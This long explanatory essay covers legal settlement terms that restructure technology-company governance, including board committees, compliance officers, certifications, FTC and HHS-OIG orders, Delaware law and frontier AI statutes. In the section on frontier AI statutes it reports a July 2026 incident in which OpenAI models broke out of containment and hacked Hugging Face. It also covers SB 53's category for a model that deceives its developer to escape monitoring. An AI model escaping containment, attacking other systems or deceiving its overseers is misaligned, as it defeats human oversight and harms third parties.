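# Settlement terms that change how technology companies are governed

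## What a governance term is and how it binds a company

A governance term is a clause in a legal settlement that changes who makes decisions in a company, who reports to whom, or who is personally accountable. Government agencies that accuse companies of wrongdoing often settle before trial, usually for money and promises about conduct rather than governance terms.

Suppose a company called Larkfield makes an app for runners. It tells users that it keeps their routes private, then sells the routes to advertisers. An agency investigates, and Larkfield wants to settle. The agency could ask for $40 million. After Larkfield paid, the same people would decide the same questions with the same incentives, apart from some fear of a second fine. Or the agency could ask for a conduct rule that bars Larkfield from selling users' routes without their consent. That would end the known wrong, and a judge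 could tell fairly easily whether Larkfield obeyed. But because the rule is based on Larkfield's past conduct, it may not apply if the company starts selling heart-rate data instead.

A governance term would cover the heart-rate data without mentioning it. Under such a clause, one employee reviews every new use of customer data before launch, and a committee of outside directors, rather than the chief executive, hires and dismisses that employee. Larkfield may still sell the data, but it has to persuade the employee first, and the chief executive cannot fire the employee for refusing. Because the clause does not ban any particular use of the data, Larkfield can comply fully and still make a bad decision.

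An agency can combine these remedies. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices in the United States, did so in its 2019 order against Facebook (now Meta). Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, stop using phone numbers given for account security to target ads, and set up a privacy committee of independent directors (FTC, 2019).

### Who runs a company

Most large American companies incorporate in Delaware, so Delaware law usually governs how they are run. Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, a board of directors manages the company or directs the people who do. Shareholders own the company but do not manage it. Open Casebook's *DGCL Sec. 141*, a teaching text, calls the provision that gives the board this authority perhaps the most important in corporate law.

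Shareholders elect the directors, and the holders of a majority of the votes can ordinarily remove any director without giving a reason. Directors cannot remove one another from the board, a rule that a Delaware court repeated in 2010, according to Mondaq's *Removal of Directors of a Delaware Corporation*. The board chooses the officers (senior managers such as the chief executive and the finance chief) or decides how the company will choose them. It can also delegate part of its work to a committee of directors. Within the limits that the board sets, a committee can use nearly all of the board's powers, but it cannot change the bylaws (the company's internal rules) or approve steps that the law reserves for a shareholder vote, such as most mergers.

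At Larkfield, shareholders elect the board, the board appoints the chief executive, and the chief executive hires nearly everyone else, including the person who checks how the company uses data. That person therefore depends on the chief executive for a salary while having to check the chief executive's plans.

Independent directors are supposed to reduce that dependence at the top. They are board members who are not employees or managers and have no tie to the company that could sway their judgment. The board itself normally decides who qualifies. Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026), which the company sent shareholders before its annual meeting, lists eleven of the twelve board nominees as independent. Several of the eleven run companies that buy advertising from Meta, but the board concluded that these dealings did not interfere with their judgment. The board may well be right, but an agency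 that wants a stricter test has to write one into the settlement.

Some founders also hold shares with extra votes. Each of Meta's Class A shares carries one vote and each Class B share carries ten. Boardroom Alpha (2026) reproduces the count from the May 2026 annual meeting: about 1,758 million Class A shares and 342 million Class B shares were present or voted by proxy. The Class B shares thus made up 16% of the shares at the meeting and carried 66% of the votes:

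(342 × 10) ÷ (342 × 10 + 1,758) ≈ 0.66

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, is a controlling shareholder, meaning he controls a majority of the votes and can elect or remove directors alone. Meta is therefore a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules, which do not require it to have a majority of independent directors, though it has chosen to have one. Meta lists this arrangement among the risks of owning its ordinary shares, in a passage quoted in a 2026 investor filing posted by the shareholder coalition ICCR (2026).

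If Larkfield's chief executive were also its controlling shareholder, the independent directors on the new committee would keep their board seats only as long as the person they were meant to restrain allowed it. Company law offers little protection against that, so anything that keeps the committee in place must come from the settlement.

### What happens when a company breaks the settlement

Larkfield's board could create the same committee by its own resolution and later abolish it the same way. A settlement prevents the board from abolishing it this way, though how firmly depends on the settlement's legal form.

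One form is the agency consent order, which the FTC (2025) describes in an overview of its powers. The agency may issue a complaint once it has "reason to believe" that a company has broken the law. The company can then sign an agreement in which it accepts a final order and gives up its right to challenge that order in court, without admitting liability. The FTC takes public comments, normally for thirty days, before it decides whether to make the order final. A company that later violates the order owes a civil penalty for each violation. To collect the penalty, the FTC has to sue in a federal district court, where the judge sets the amount and can also issue an injunction ordering the company to do something or stop doing it. Violations of a governance term are harder to count than violations of a conduct rule because a vacant committee seat, for example, has no victims to count. The FTC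 Act deals with this by treating each day of a continuing failure as a separate violation.

Alternatively, the two sides can have a judge sign their agreed order as a court judgment, called a consent decree or a stipulated order. The Facebook order is one example, and the FTC noted in its announcement that such orders "have the force of law" once the judge approves and signs them. A company that then disobeys the order is in contempt of court. The government returns to the same court and has to prove only that the company broke the order, not that the original accusations were true. The judge can impose fines that grow until the company complies and, in extreme cases, can jail individuals.

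A consent decree is still partly a bargain, and US courts have never quite settled how much weight to give that. In a 1961 case summarised by Justia, several railway unions were under a decree that barred them from making union membership a condition of work. Congress then made such arrangements legal, but the trial judge refused to change the decree. The Supreme Court held that this was an error, because a decree is "a judicial act, and not a mere contract". A company under a twenty-year order can use the same reasoning to ask for relief if the law changes. When deciding what a decree covers, though, courts have leaned towards treating it as a contract. *Enforcement of Antitrust Consent Decrees by Contempt Proceedings and Civil Actions*, a law review note, criticised the Supreme Court for a "contract" reading so restrictive that it threatened to make decrees useless. Judges who read a decree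 this way enforce its words rather than its purpose. It would be very hard to enforce by contempt a clause that gives Larkfield's reviewer "appropriate authority", but not a clause under which only the committee may dismiss the reviewer.

The memorandum of understanding, a signed agreement not backed by an order, is the weakest of the common forms. California and OpenAI used one in October 2025. If the company breaks its promise, the government must sue, show that the document is a binding contract, prove the breach, and win a judgment. It can seek contempt only if the company then disobeys that judgment. The same promise about a board committee is therefore harder to enforce in a memorandum than in a court order.

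The parties can make up much of the difference by agreeing on penalties in advance. The best-developed example comes from the inspector general's office of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS-OIG), which investigates fraud against public health insurance. HHS-OIG's *Corporate Integrity Agreement* (2026) with a company called Modern Nuclear sets penalties of up to $2,500 for each day of non-compliance and up to $50,000 for each false certification. For a material breach, HHS-OIG can exclude the company from Medicare, Medicaid and all other federal health programmes for up to five years. In any dispute the company must prove that it complied, and it has agreed to accept the decision of the department's own judges and appeals board without going to court. Failure to comply with the clause on the compliance officer is immediately a material breach, while failure to comply with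 the clause on board oversight becomes one only after HHS-OIG has demanded a daily penalty for it.

HHS-OIG has carried out these threats. In January 2021 it excluded Grace and Theophilus Egbujor for five years. An outside reviewer had identified overpayments that the Egbujors did not repay, and they then failed to pay the resulting $1,322,500 in agreed penalties.

### Committee, officer, certification

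Governance terms mostly use three devices, often together. One is a board committee, which moves a decision from executives to independent directors. The executive who gains from a launch has the strongest reason to resolve a doubtful legal question in its favor, so the settlement gives the question to people whose pay and standing depend much less on the launch. But independent directors also know less about the company, because they have other jobs and learn about it largely from its managers. The Delaware Code fully protects directors who rely in good faith on what officers and employees report to them. A committee with no other source of information can end up approving whatever management proposes.

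A designated compliance officer is an employee whom the company must name as responsible for the programme that the settlement requires. The theory is that someone inside the company usually knows about a problem early, and will report it more readily if they won't lose their job for doing so and nobody can intercept the message. Under the Modern Nuclear agreement, the officer has direct access to the board at any time, reports to it at least quarterly, and must have enough stature to deal with other senior leaders as an equal. The officer may not lead or report to the legal or finance departments, or have any responsibility for billing, claims or contracting. The agreement doesn't explain these restrictions, but the likely reasons are that a company's lawyers have to defend it and that an officer who also ran billing would be checking their own work.

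Giving an officer access does not protect the officer from dismissal. The Modern Nuclear officer may report to the chief executive, and the clause does not prevent the chief executive from dismissing the officer, as long as the company tells HHS-OIG within five days. The FTC gave Facebook's compliance officers more protection by allowing only the board committee to remove them.

The third device, certification, is a signed statement by a named person that the company is complying. It is aimed at the executive who can truthfully say "nobody told me". That defence is often available in a large company, and an executive who suspects a problem may avoid asking in order to keep it. A certificate can make ignorance risky, but one given only "to the best of my knowledge" protects the signer who knows least. At Modern Nuclear the chief executive and the compliance officer must therefore also certify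 that they have made a reasonable inquiry into what their reports to the government contain. Every director signs a yearly resolution that the board has inquired into the compliance programme and found it effective. If the board cannot adopt the resolution, it must explain why in writing. The $50,000 penalty for a false certificate falls on the company. Facebook's order was harsher in this respect too, since a false certificate exposes Zuckerberg and the compliance officers to civil and criminal penalties as individuals.

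### Where the devices came from

Governance terms were used in other industries before they reached technology companies. HHS-OIG has for many years negotiated corporate integrity agreements when it settles fraud cases. Its *About Corporate Integrity Agreements* lists their standard contents, which include a compliance officer, a compliance committee, an independent reviewer and annual reports, all for a term of five years. The agency's bargaining power comes from its authority to exclude providers from programs such as Medicare. On a page archived in 2008, HHS-OIG explained that false claims give it this authority, and that providers who settle often deny having done anything wrong. They accept the terms anyway because a laboratory or clinic that depends on Medicare payments would much rather be supervised for five years than lose those payments for the same period.

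The terms have grown stricter over time. HHS-OIG's *Corporate Integrity Agreement* (2009) with Quest Diagnostics, a laboratory company, already required the compliance officer to report to the chief executive and a board committee, and not to be subordinate to the general counsel or the finance chief. The template that HHS-OIG presented in April 2026 adds requirements for the board. According to *Inside OIG's New CIA Template* (2026), a summary by the law firm Arnold & Porter, the board must now have at least one independent member, which rules out the all-insider boards common at privately held companies. It must also hire an outside expert to evaluate the compliance programme, and meet the compliance officer every quarter without managers or company lawyers present. The Modern Nuclear agreement of the same spring is looser on this last point than the summary suggests, because it mentions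 the private meeting only as an example ("e.g.") of how a board might carry out its quarterly review.

Five years of supervision under an integrity agreement may not change a company permanently. HHS-OIG's *What's New* (2026) lists a new agreement with Quest Diagnostics on November 12, 2026, seventeen years after the earlier one. This is weak evidence, because it is a single case and the two agreements may concern quite different conduct.

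Certification by top executives owes more to accounting. After the frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the *Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002* to make corporate disclosures more accurate and reliable. The Act applies to public companies in general, including those never accused of wrongdoing. It sets rules for board audit committees and requires chief executives and finance chiefs to certify their companies' financial reports. Under the U.S. Code, the signing officers must also state that they have designed internal controls to bring material information to their attention, which makes it harder for them to claim ignorance than a duty to inquire would.

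The FTC drew on both traditions in its order against Facebook, but it had no equivalent of the threat that makes health-care companies sign, which is that Medicare can stop paying them. Facebook's revenue comes from advertisers, and no agency can cut it off from them.

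## Finding the legal power to demand a governance term

An agency that cannot cut off a company's revenue has to use what it could win in court as leverage. Few companies will give up control over a board committee to avoid an order that no judge would grant. Anyone who wants a governance term should therefore first work out what a judge could order after a trial, and then how much more the company can agree to.

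### What a court could order after a trial

Suppose the FTC wins a case against Larkfield for selling routes it promised to keep private. The narrowest order would forbid Larkfield to sell routes, but the Supreme Court has long let the agency go further. In *Jacob Siegel Co. v. FTC* (1946), it held that judges should leave the agency's choice of remedy alone unless the remedy has "no reasonable relation" to the unlawful practice. In *FTC v. Ruberoid Co.* (1952), it added that the agency may "close all roads to the prohibited goal", including methods the company has not yet tried. Under this approach, which lawyers call fencing-in, an order against Larkfield could cover heart-rate data as well as routes, even though Larkfield never sold any heart-rate data.

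To decide how far an order may reach beyond the original violation, appeals courts ask how serious and deliberate the violation was, whether the company has broken the law before, and how easily it could repeat the deception with another product. Courts developed these questions in advertising and pricing cases, and they are harder to apply to a board committee. The FTC would have to connect the violation to how Larkfield makes decisions, for example by proving that the chief executive overruled an employee who objected to the sale. If the sale was one manager's mistake, Larkfield could argue that a committee of independent directors has no reasonable relation to the violation.

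A remedy that passes this test can still fail because of its wording. LabMD, a cancer-testing laboratory, exposed a 1,718-page file with the personal details of 9,300 people through LimeWire, a file-sharing program on its billing manager's work computer. The FTC ordered LabMD to maintain a security programme "reasonably designed" to protect such data. In *LabMD, Inc. v. Fed. Trade Comm'n* (2018), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit was willing to assume that LabMD's carelessness was an unfair practice, but it threw the order out as unenforceable. The judges imagined a hearing at which the FTC's expert calls some security measure essential and LabMD's equally qualified expert disagrees. The judge would have no basis in the order for deciding which expert was right. A judge who kept adding measures would be managing the business, "as if the Commission was LabMD's chief executive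 officer".

A company might read that remark as a ban on governance terms, since an agency that redesigns a board comes closer to running the company than one that requires better passwords. But a clause about who may dismiss an officer easily meets the specificity requirement, because a judge can determine who dismissed the officer without an expert. The LabMD order included a modest governance term, which required the company to name an employee accountable for the security programme. The court vacated the whole order without discussing that term separately.

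The court also complained that the order "contains no prohibitions" and does not tell LabMD to stop any specific act, which is harder for an agency to answer. The same complaint applies to an order to create a committee, however exact its wording. A company can use this argument if it resists a governance term at trial, but gives it up by settling.

The law firm Alston & Bird warned in *LabMD* (2018) against assuming that the ruling had ended the FTC's work on data security. The Eleventh Circuit's decision binds only the federal courts of Alabama, Florida and Georgia, but the FTC Act lets a company challenge an agency order wherever it does business, so a national company can choose that circuit. The ruling, which rejected a vague order, helped lead the FTC to add governance terms to its settlements. In January 2020 Andrew Smith, who then ran the FTC's consumer protection bureau, wrote that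 the agency had made its data-security orders more specific, partly because of LabMD, and had added yearly reports to the board and yearly certifications by a senior officer.

State attorneys general work under different statutes, and California's is unusually broad. It forbids any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business act or practice", as quoted in *California's Unfair Competition Law*. *Business and Professions Code Section 17203* (California Legislature, 2023) lets a court make whatever orders "may be necessary to prevent" such a practice, including appointing a receiver, an outsider who takes control of a company or its property under the court's supervision. The state can argue that a judge who has the power to take a company out of its managers' control can also require them to share one decision with a committee.

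Larkfield could answer that California's lawmakers name gentler forms of supervision when they want to authorise them. *Corporations Code section 25530*, on securities violations, lists a "monitor" beside the receiver, and section 17203 does not. This answer is weak because section 17203 introduces the receiver with the word "including", so the receiver is only an example. Larkfield would do better to rely on the word "necessary". California judges do not issue injunctions against a wrong that has ended and is unlikely to recur, and the state would have to explain why a plain ban on selling data would not be enough. The state's best evidence would be an earlier promise that Larkfield broke.

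New York's Executive Law section 63(12) requires more at the start, because the attorney general must show repeated or persistent fraud or illegality in the conduct of a business. The court can then stop the fraud or the business activity and order repayment. The section does not mention committees or compliance officers, but a judge has used it to impose similar oversight on an unwilling company. In February 2024, after finding that the Trump Organization had inflated the value of its assets to lenders and insurers, a New York trial judge kept a court-appointed monitor in place for at least three years, ordered the company to install an independent director of compliance, and temporarily barred several executives from running New York companies. In August 2025 an appeals court cancelled the money award of roughly half a billion dollars but left these terms standing. The case is a weak precedent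 because the five appeal judges disagreed sharply about it, but it is still better evidence than any FTC case that a court can impose governance terms under a general fraud statute.

### What a company can agree to

A settlement can contain more than a court could have ordered. The leading federal case is *Local No. 93 v. City of Cleveland* (1986). Black and Hispanic firefighters had sued Cleveland over promotions, and they and the city agreed to a decree that reserved some promotions for minority firefighters. The firefighters' union objected that the federal law against job discrimination did not let courts give such benefits to people who had not personally suffered discrimination. The Supreme Court held that, whether or not this limit applied to relief ordered after a trial, it did not apply to relief the parties had agreed on.

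The Court held that such a decree must resolve a dispute within the issuing court's jurisdiction, fall within the general scope of the case made in the pleadings, and further the objectives of the law on which the complaint is based. The parties may not agree to anything that law forbids.

Because of the condition about pleadings, an agency that wants a governance term should plead facts about how the company made its decisions, even when it does not need them to prove the violation. If a complaint against Larkfield alleges only that the company sold routes, a committee with power over every use of customer data is hard to tie to the case. The connection is clearer if the complaint also alleges that the chief executive overruled the employee who objected, since the committee would address that problem.

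The Court also held that a decree cannot impose duties on someone who did not agree to it. Cleveland's union lost partly because the decree imposed no duties on it. This rule leaves a serious gap at a company with a controlling shareholder. An injunction binds the company and any officers and agents who know of it, but a founder who votes to remove an independent director can say that he acted as an owner, not as an officer. The settlement is safer if the founder signs it personally and promises how he will vote.

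Federal judges seldom reject a government agency's settlement. Judge Timothy Kelly approved the Facebook order in April 2020 over the objections of privacy groups, although he called the alleged conduct "stunning" and doubted whether existing laws were adequate.

California's rule on agreed judgments is looser. The state's Supreme Court explained in *California State Automobile Association Inter-Insurance Bureau v. Superior Court* (1990) that a judge who enters an agreed judgment performs a judicial act and must use independent judgment. The judge may reject terms that violate public policy or rest on a mistake of law, but the terms need not resemble what the state could have won. Under section 664.6 of the Code of Civil Procedure, the parties can also ask the court to keep jurisdiction, so the state can later return to the same court instead of filing a new suit.

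Obtaining the judgment may be easier than deterring the company from violating it. California's penalty for intentionally violating an unfair-competition injunction is at most $6,000 for each violation, or for each day of a continuing one, so a year-long violation would cost up to about $2.2 million. The ordinary fine for contempt in California's courts is at most $1,000, though a judge can jail a person who refuses to perform an act the court ordered until that person performs it. A large technology company could treat the fines as a minor expense, so a California settlement needs to specify its own penalties, as HHS-OIG's agreements do. The drafter cannot set them arbitrarily high, because California courts have struck down agreed penalties in private settlements when the amount bore no reasonable relation to the expected harm.

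### What the frontier AI statutes add

Consumer law applies to a frontier developer as it does to Larkfield. California, New York and Illinois have also passed laws for frontier developers, but only California's is in force. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amendment in March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and the Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The Illinois law takes effect on the same day, but its framework and audit duties begin on January 1, 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

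The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, places most of its duties on large frontier developers. These are companies that have trained a model, or begun to train one, with more than 10^26 computing operations and that had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must write, publish and obey a frontier framework describing how it handles catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten subjects, including "instituting internal governance practices" to ensure that the company carries out the rest. SB 53 lets the company choose those practices, so a developer would probably comply whether it gave its safety team authority over releases or promised that senior leaders would discuss risks every quarter.

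Under SB 53, a company that fails to follow a governance practice it has published violates the law. But the company can change the practice, and it has 30 days after a material change to publish the new framework and its reasons. A developer that has promised its safety team a veto could withdraw it before a difficult launch and explain the change a month later. A settlement can prohibit such changes, which is the strongest reason for the state to seek a governance term even from a company that SB 53 already covers.

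SB 53's penalties are small. Only California's attorney general can sue for them, and the maximum is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of the yearly revenue of the smallest company that the law treats as large. Late amendments cut the maximum from $10 million, according to a California Assembly analysis. The law mentions injunctions only in its whistleblower chapter. Under that chapter, employees responsible for assessing or managing the most serious risks can ask a court to order the company not to retaliate against them for reporting a danger or a violation, and the company cannot suspend that order by appealing. The chapter does not give an employee who warns the authorities about a release any power to stop it.

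New York copied most of this. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the amendment that rewrote the RAISE Act, repeats the clause on internal governance practices almost word for word, but requires a developer to describe its practices "in detail". The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A new office in the state's financial regulator can also fine a company $1,000 a day for failing to file a disclosure statement, according to the New York Legislature's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (2026). The original Act allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation, as the New York Legislature's *N.Y. General Business § 1422* (2026) still shows. It also expressly allowed injunctions, but the amendment dropped that express authority.

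The Illinois law follows the same pattern but also requires large developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe this as a significant step beyond the other two states. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, through civil penalties, and Wilson Sonsini note that it expressly rules out private lawsuits. It also imposes governance and risk-management duties, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The audit may matter more for governance than the penalties because it could give the state evidence that a company lacks a practice described in its framework. A state needs such evidence before it can demand a governance term.

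California has a good argument that it could still obtain an injunction for a breach of SB 53. Its unfair-competition law treats a violation of almost any other law as an "unlawful" business practice, and section 17203 allows courts to issue broad orders against such practices. SB 53 also provides that it does not limit "any rights or remedies under existing law". A developer would reply that the legislature deliberately chose disclosure and modest fines. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 in the same way, as a law under which the state trusts companies to design their own risk practices and then checks what they claim. On that view, a judge who orders a company to create a particular committee overrides a choice that the legislature left to the company.

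The state has the stronger side of this argument in California, because the clause plainly preserves other remedies. New York's Act contains the same clause, and its attorney general could argue that repeated violations are "illegality" under section 63(12). But a New York judge would also have to consider why the legislature removed injunctions from the Act. In either state, the most natural injunction would require the company to follow its own framework. To win a stronger structure than the framework describes, the state would have to prove that the existing structure had failed.

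Another limit became clear in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke out of containment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California concluded the incident did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting. That conclusion is understandable given the law's definition of a "critical safety incident". The definition covers theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and loss of control over a model, but only if someone dies or is physically injured. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. A break-in that injures nobody and causes less damage than that is not covered.

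One category in the definition requires no injury. It covers a model that deceives its own developer to escape monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and materially raises catastrophic risk. Hacking another company is not enough by itself. The Assembly analysis shows that lawmakers narrowed some categories to actual harm late in the process. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, called the result a mistake, and that OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law. The threshold governs only the duty to report, so the attorney general can still seek a penalty if containment fails because a developer ignored its own framework.

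As of early December 2026, no federal law displaces any of the three state statutes. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal a state statute. Congress could override the statutes, and SB 53 expressly does not apply where federal law preempts it. A House draft from June 2026 would block state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A Senate draft, reported in September, would also override them and would let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

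If such a bill passed, a company could seek relief in court from a settlement that rests only on SB 53 by arguing that the law had changed. A state can reduce this risk by also pleading a violation of its general consumer law. Congress may leave that law in place when it displaces AI-specific rules, though much would depend on the bill's wording.

### Whether Delaware law stands in the way

Even if a state has the power to demand a governance term, the company may reply that its board is not allowed to agree to it. Under section 141(a) of Delaware's corporation law, the board manages the company unless that law or the company's certificate of incorporation (its founding document) provides otherwise. Under section 141(c), only directors can sit on a board committee. A settlement therefore cannot turn a panel of outside scientists into a board committee, and a government nominee could join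 a committee only after becoming a director in the ordinary way.

The question of how much power a board can sign away became pressing in February 2024, when Vice Chancellor Travis Laster, a Delaware judge, ruled on an agreement between Ken Moelis and the investment bank he founded. The agreement, made shortly before the bank sold shares to the public, required the board to get Moelis's approval for 18 kinds of decision and to give his nominees places on its committees. Laster held that these clauses violated section 141 because they took too much judgment away from the directors, though most of them would have been lawful in the certificate of incorporation. The Delaware Supreme Court reversed him in January 2026 because the shareholder had sued too late, without finding that the clauses were lawful.

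Without waiting for the appeal, Delaware's legislature added section 122(18), which from August 2024 allowed a company to make contracts of this kind with current or future shareholders. Such a contract can require someone's consent before the company acts, as long as the same clause would be lawful in the certificate of incorporation. A state attorney general is not a shareholder, so the amendment does not directly cover a settlement. But it makes it harder to argue that Delaware law treats every such promise as interference with the board's authority.

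Laster also distinguished internal governance arrangements from commercial contracts. A bank can forbid a borrower to pay dividends, and nobody thinks the bank has taken over the board. A settlement resembles a loan agreement because the company makes it with an outsider to get something it wants, the end of a lawsuit, but its terms may be very close to what Moelis had. The drafter can avoid most of the problem by having the board create the committee under section 141(c), with directors as its members, and promise in the settlement not to dissolve it. A stronger power, such as a veto that the full board cannot override, is safer in the certificate of incorporation. Amending the certificate takes a shareholder vote, so a controlling shareholder can secure or block the amendment.

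Even a term that complies with section 141 faces an objection if a state other than the company's home state demands it. American courts follow the internal affairs doctrine, under which the law of a company's home state governs relations among its directors, officers and shareholders. The Supreme Court explained in *Edgar v. MITE Corp.* (1982) that only one state should have this authority, because otherwise a company could face conflicting demands. If California requires a Delaware company to put certain people on a committee, it seems to violate the doctrine. This objection matters for California's November 2026 suit against OpenAI, whose for-profit company is incorporated in Delaware.

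A 2018 California law required companies with headquarters in the state to have women on their boards, wherever they were incorporated. A Los Angeles judge struck it down in 2022 for violating the state constitution's guarantee of equal protection. The ruling therefore did not settle whether California could regulate the boards of companies incorporated in Delaware at all.

The usual reply to the complaint that California is imposing its corporate law on other states' companies is that the company consented. The company's own directors, whom California did not choose, use their powers under Delaware law to accept a committee rather than go to trial. This answers the complaint and explains why a state should prefer an agreed term to one that a judge imposes, but it does not prove that the board had the power to agree. In *Quickturn Design Systems v. Shapiro* (1998), the Delaware Supreme Court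 struck down a takeover defence that would have restricted newly elected directors for six months, because it kept them from using their full authority on a fundamental question. A shareholder could make the same argument against a twenty-year promise never to change a committee.

The Constitution requires Delaware's courts to respect a final judgment from California, including an agreed one, even if they think California got the law wrong. A memorandum of understanding, such as the one OpenAI signed in 2025, has no such protection. But the protection mainly concerns those who took part in the case. In *Baker v. General Motors* (1998), General Motors and a former employee had agreed in a Michigan court that he would not testify against the company. The US Supreme Court held that this could not stop people who had not taken part in the Michigan case from calling him as a witness in Missouri.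 A shareholder who challenges a governance term in Delaware might rely on that decision. The company would answer that it had represented its shareholders in the California case, and it is unclear who would win.

Federal agencies have an easier time because a valid federal order prevails over conflicting state law, including Delaware's corporation law. That advantage may not extend to every term the parties agree to. In *League of Residential Neighborhood Advocates v. City of Los Angeles* (2007), the federal appeals court for the western states refused to let the city use a federal settlement to avoid its own zoning rules when no court had found a violation of federal law. The case concerned a public body, and courts may treat a private company differently. Still, an FTC lawyer who bargains for more than the agency could have won at trial would be wise to make sure the extra terms comply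 with Delaware law.

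## Setting up a board committee that the chief executive does not control

The FTC required Facebook to set up a privacy committee after an ordinary conduct order had failed. In 2011 the agency accused Facebook of deceiving its users by, among other things, making public some friend lists that they had marked private and saying that apps could see only the information they needed, when the apps could see nearly all of a user's information. Facebook settled, and the resulting 2012 order placed requirements on the company but none on its board of directors. Facebook could not misrepresent how it protected users' information, needed their consent before overriding their privacy settings, and had to run a privacy programme that an outside firm would assess every two years.

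According to the government's later complaint, Facebook began breaking that order within months. The FTC alleged that Facebook removed a notice on its main privacy page warning that apps used by a person's friends could also see that person's information, although the sharing continued. In April 2014 Facebook announced that it would stop giving apps data about users' friends, but it privately told existing developers that they had another year, and some still had access in June 2018. It was also more lenient with developers who broke its rules but brought in a lot of revenue. Chopra (2019) pointed out in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra* that PricewaterhouseCoopers was assessing the privacy programme during this time.

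The FTC opened its investigation in March 2018, after news reports that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had harvested data on millions of Facebook users through a personality quiz. The Department of Justice's *Plaintiff's Consent Motion for Entry of Stipulated Order* (2019) explains the $5 billion penalty. The FTC counted about 900 million views of pages with allegedly deceptive statements and treated each view as a violation, so the penalty came to $5.56 per view. The FTC's previous record was $168 million. Facebook neither admitted nor denied the allegations.

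The FTC's five commissioners approved the settlement three to two in July 2019, and Judge Timothy Kelly of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2020) entered it the following April. He wrote that the allegations suggested Facebook's executives made privacy decisions with "grossly insufficient transparency and accountability". An agency needs that kind of link between violation and remedy for a governance term. But Kelly asked only whether the settlement cleared a "modest bar of reasonableness", a much easier test than whether the committee would work. EPIC, a privacy group that had opposed the deal, reports in *Court Approves FTC-Facebook Deal, But Says Data Protection Laws Need Updating* (2020) that he also said he "might well have fashioned different remedies" and might defer less to the FTC next time. The FTC (2020) then wrote the new terms into the 2012 order, again by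 a three-to-two vote. They last twenty years, and that period restarts if the government files a new complaint alleging a violation.

### Who sits on the committee

The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Stipulated Order for Civil Penalty, Monetary Judgment, and Injunctive Relief* (2019) gave Facebook 120 days to create an Independent Privacy Committee. Every member must be an independent director who can understand compliance programmes, can read privacy policies and has any other experience the job reasonably requires. The order sets no minimum number of members.

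The board may not nominate a director, or appoint or remove a member of the privacy committee, unless a second committee, the Independent Nominating Committee, has recommended it. Zuckerberg therefore cannot have the board put an ally on the privacy committee over the nominating committee's objection. The nominating committee can only recommend, so the board must still agree.

The committee's independence depends on the independence of the people who nominate its members. The order defines an independent director as someone who is not an executive or employee and has no relationship that would interfere with independent judgment "in the opinion of the Independent Nominating Committee". The nominating committee must itself consist of independent directors, so its members judge their own independence. The FTC must approve the outside assessor but has no say over who sits on either committee.

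The definition allows people who used to work for the founder to serve, as Meta's 2026 proxy statement shows. Peggy Alford, who chairs the nominating committee, was chief financial officer and head of operations at the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, the philanthropic organisation that Zuckerberg founded with his wife, from 2017 to 2019. In 2026 her committee recommended her for the committee that now oversees privacy, and the board appointed her from May. Alford has since held senior posts at PayPal and eBay, and her old job does not prove that she is loyal to Zuckerberg now. Still, a drafter who wanted more distance from the founder could have excluded anyone who had worked for him in the previous five or ten years, and the FTC's order has no such rule.

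### What it takes to remove a member

The settlement required Facebook to amend its certificate of incorporation to protect committee members from being fired. The amendment concerns votes by shareholders, not directors, so the FTC was wrong when it announced that only "a supermajority of the Facebook board" could fire a committee member. Facebook may not change the amendment while the order lasts.

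Under the amendment, shareholders need two-thirds of the voting power of all outstanding shares to remove a member "solely" for good-faith work on the committee, or to remove a member for a different reason with the intent of getting around that rule. Any other removal takes a simple majority, which Zuckerberg has by himself. Chopra, the committee's sharpest critic, overstated this protection when he wrote that removing any member required two-thirds.

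Where the two-thirds rule does apply, its strength depends on how many votes the founder already has. If Larkfield's founder holds 58% of the votes, he is 8.7 percentage points short. The other shareholders hold 42%, so he needs about 21% of their votes. For a founder with a fraction *f* of all votes, the fraction he needs from everyone else is:

(2/3 − *f*) ÷ (1 − *f*)

In 2019, according to Chopra, Zuckerberg controlled "nearly 60%" of the votes. By April 2026 he had 60.8%.

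| Founder's share of all votes | Points short of two-thirds | Share of the other votes he needs |
|---|---|---|
| 58% (Larkfield's founder) | 8.7 | 21% |
| Just under 60% (Zuckerberg, 2019) | About 7 | About 17% |
| 60.8% (Zuckerberg, 2026) | 5.9 | 15% |

Under a simple majority, Zuckerberg would need no outside votes, so the rule gives outside shareholders a say they otherwise lack. The threshold also counts all shares, including those that nobody votes, so a shareholder who doesn't vote is in effect voting to keep the member. According to Meta's *Submission of Matters to a Vote of Security Holders* (2026), 92.19% of the voting power was present at the May 2026 meeting. Zuckerberg would have needed about 19% of the outside votes present to remove a protected director. BlackRock and Fidelity's parent company, the two largest outside holders in the proxy statement, together have 5.2% of the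 votes, slightly less than he would have needed.

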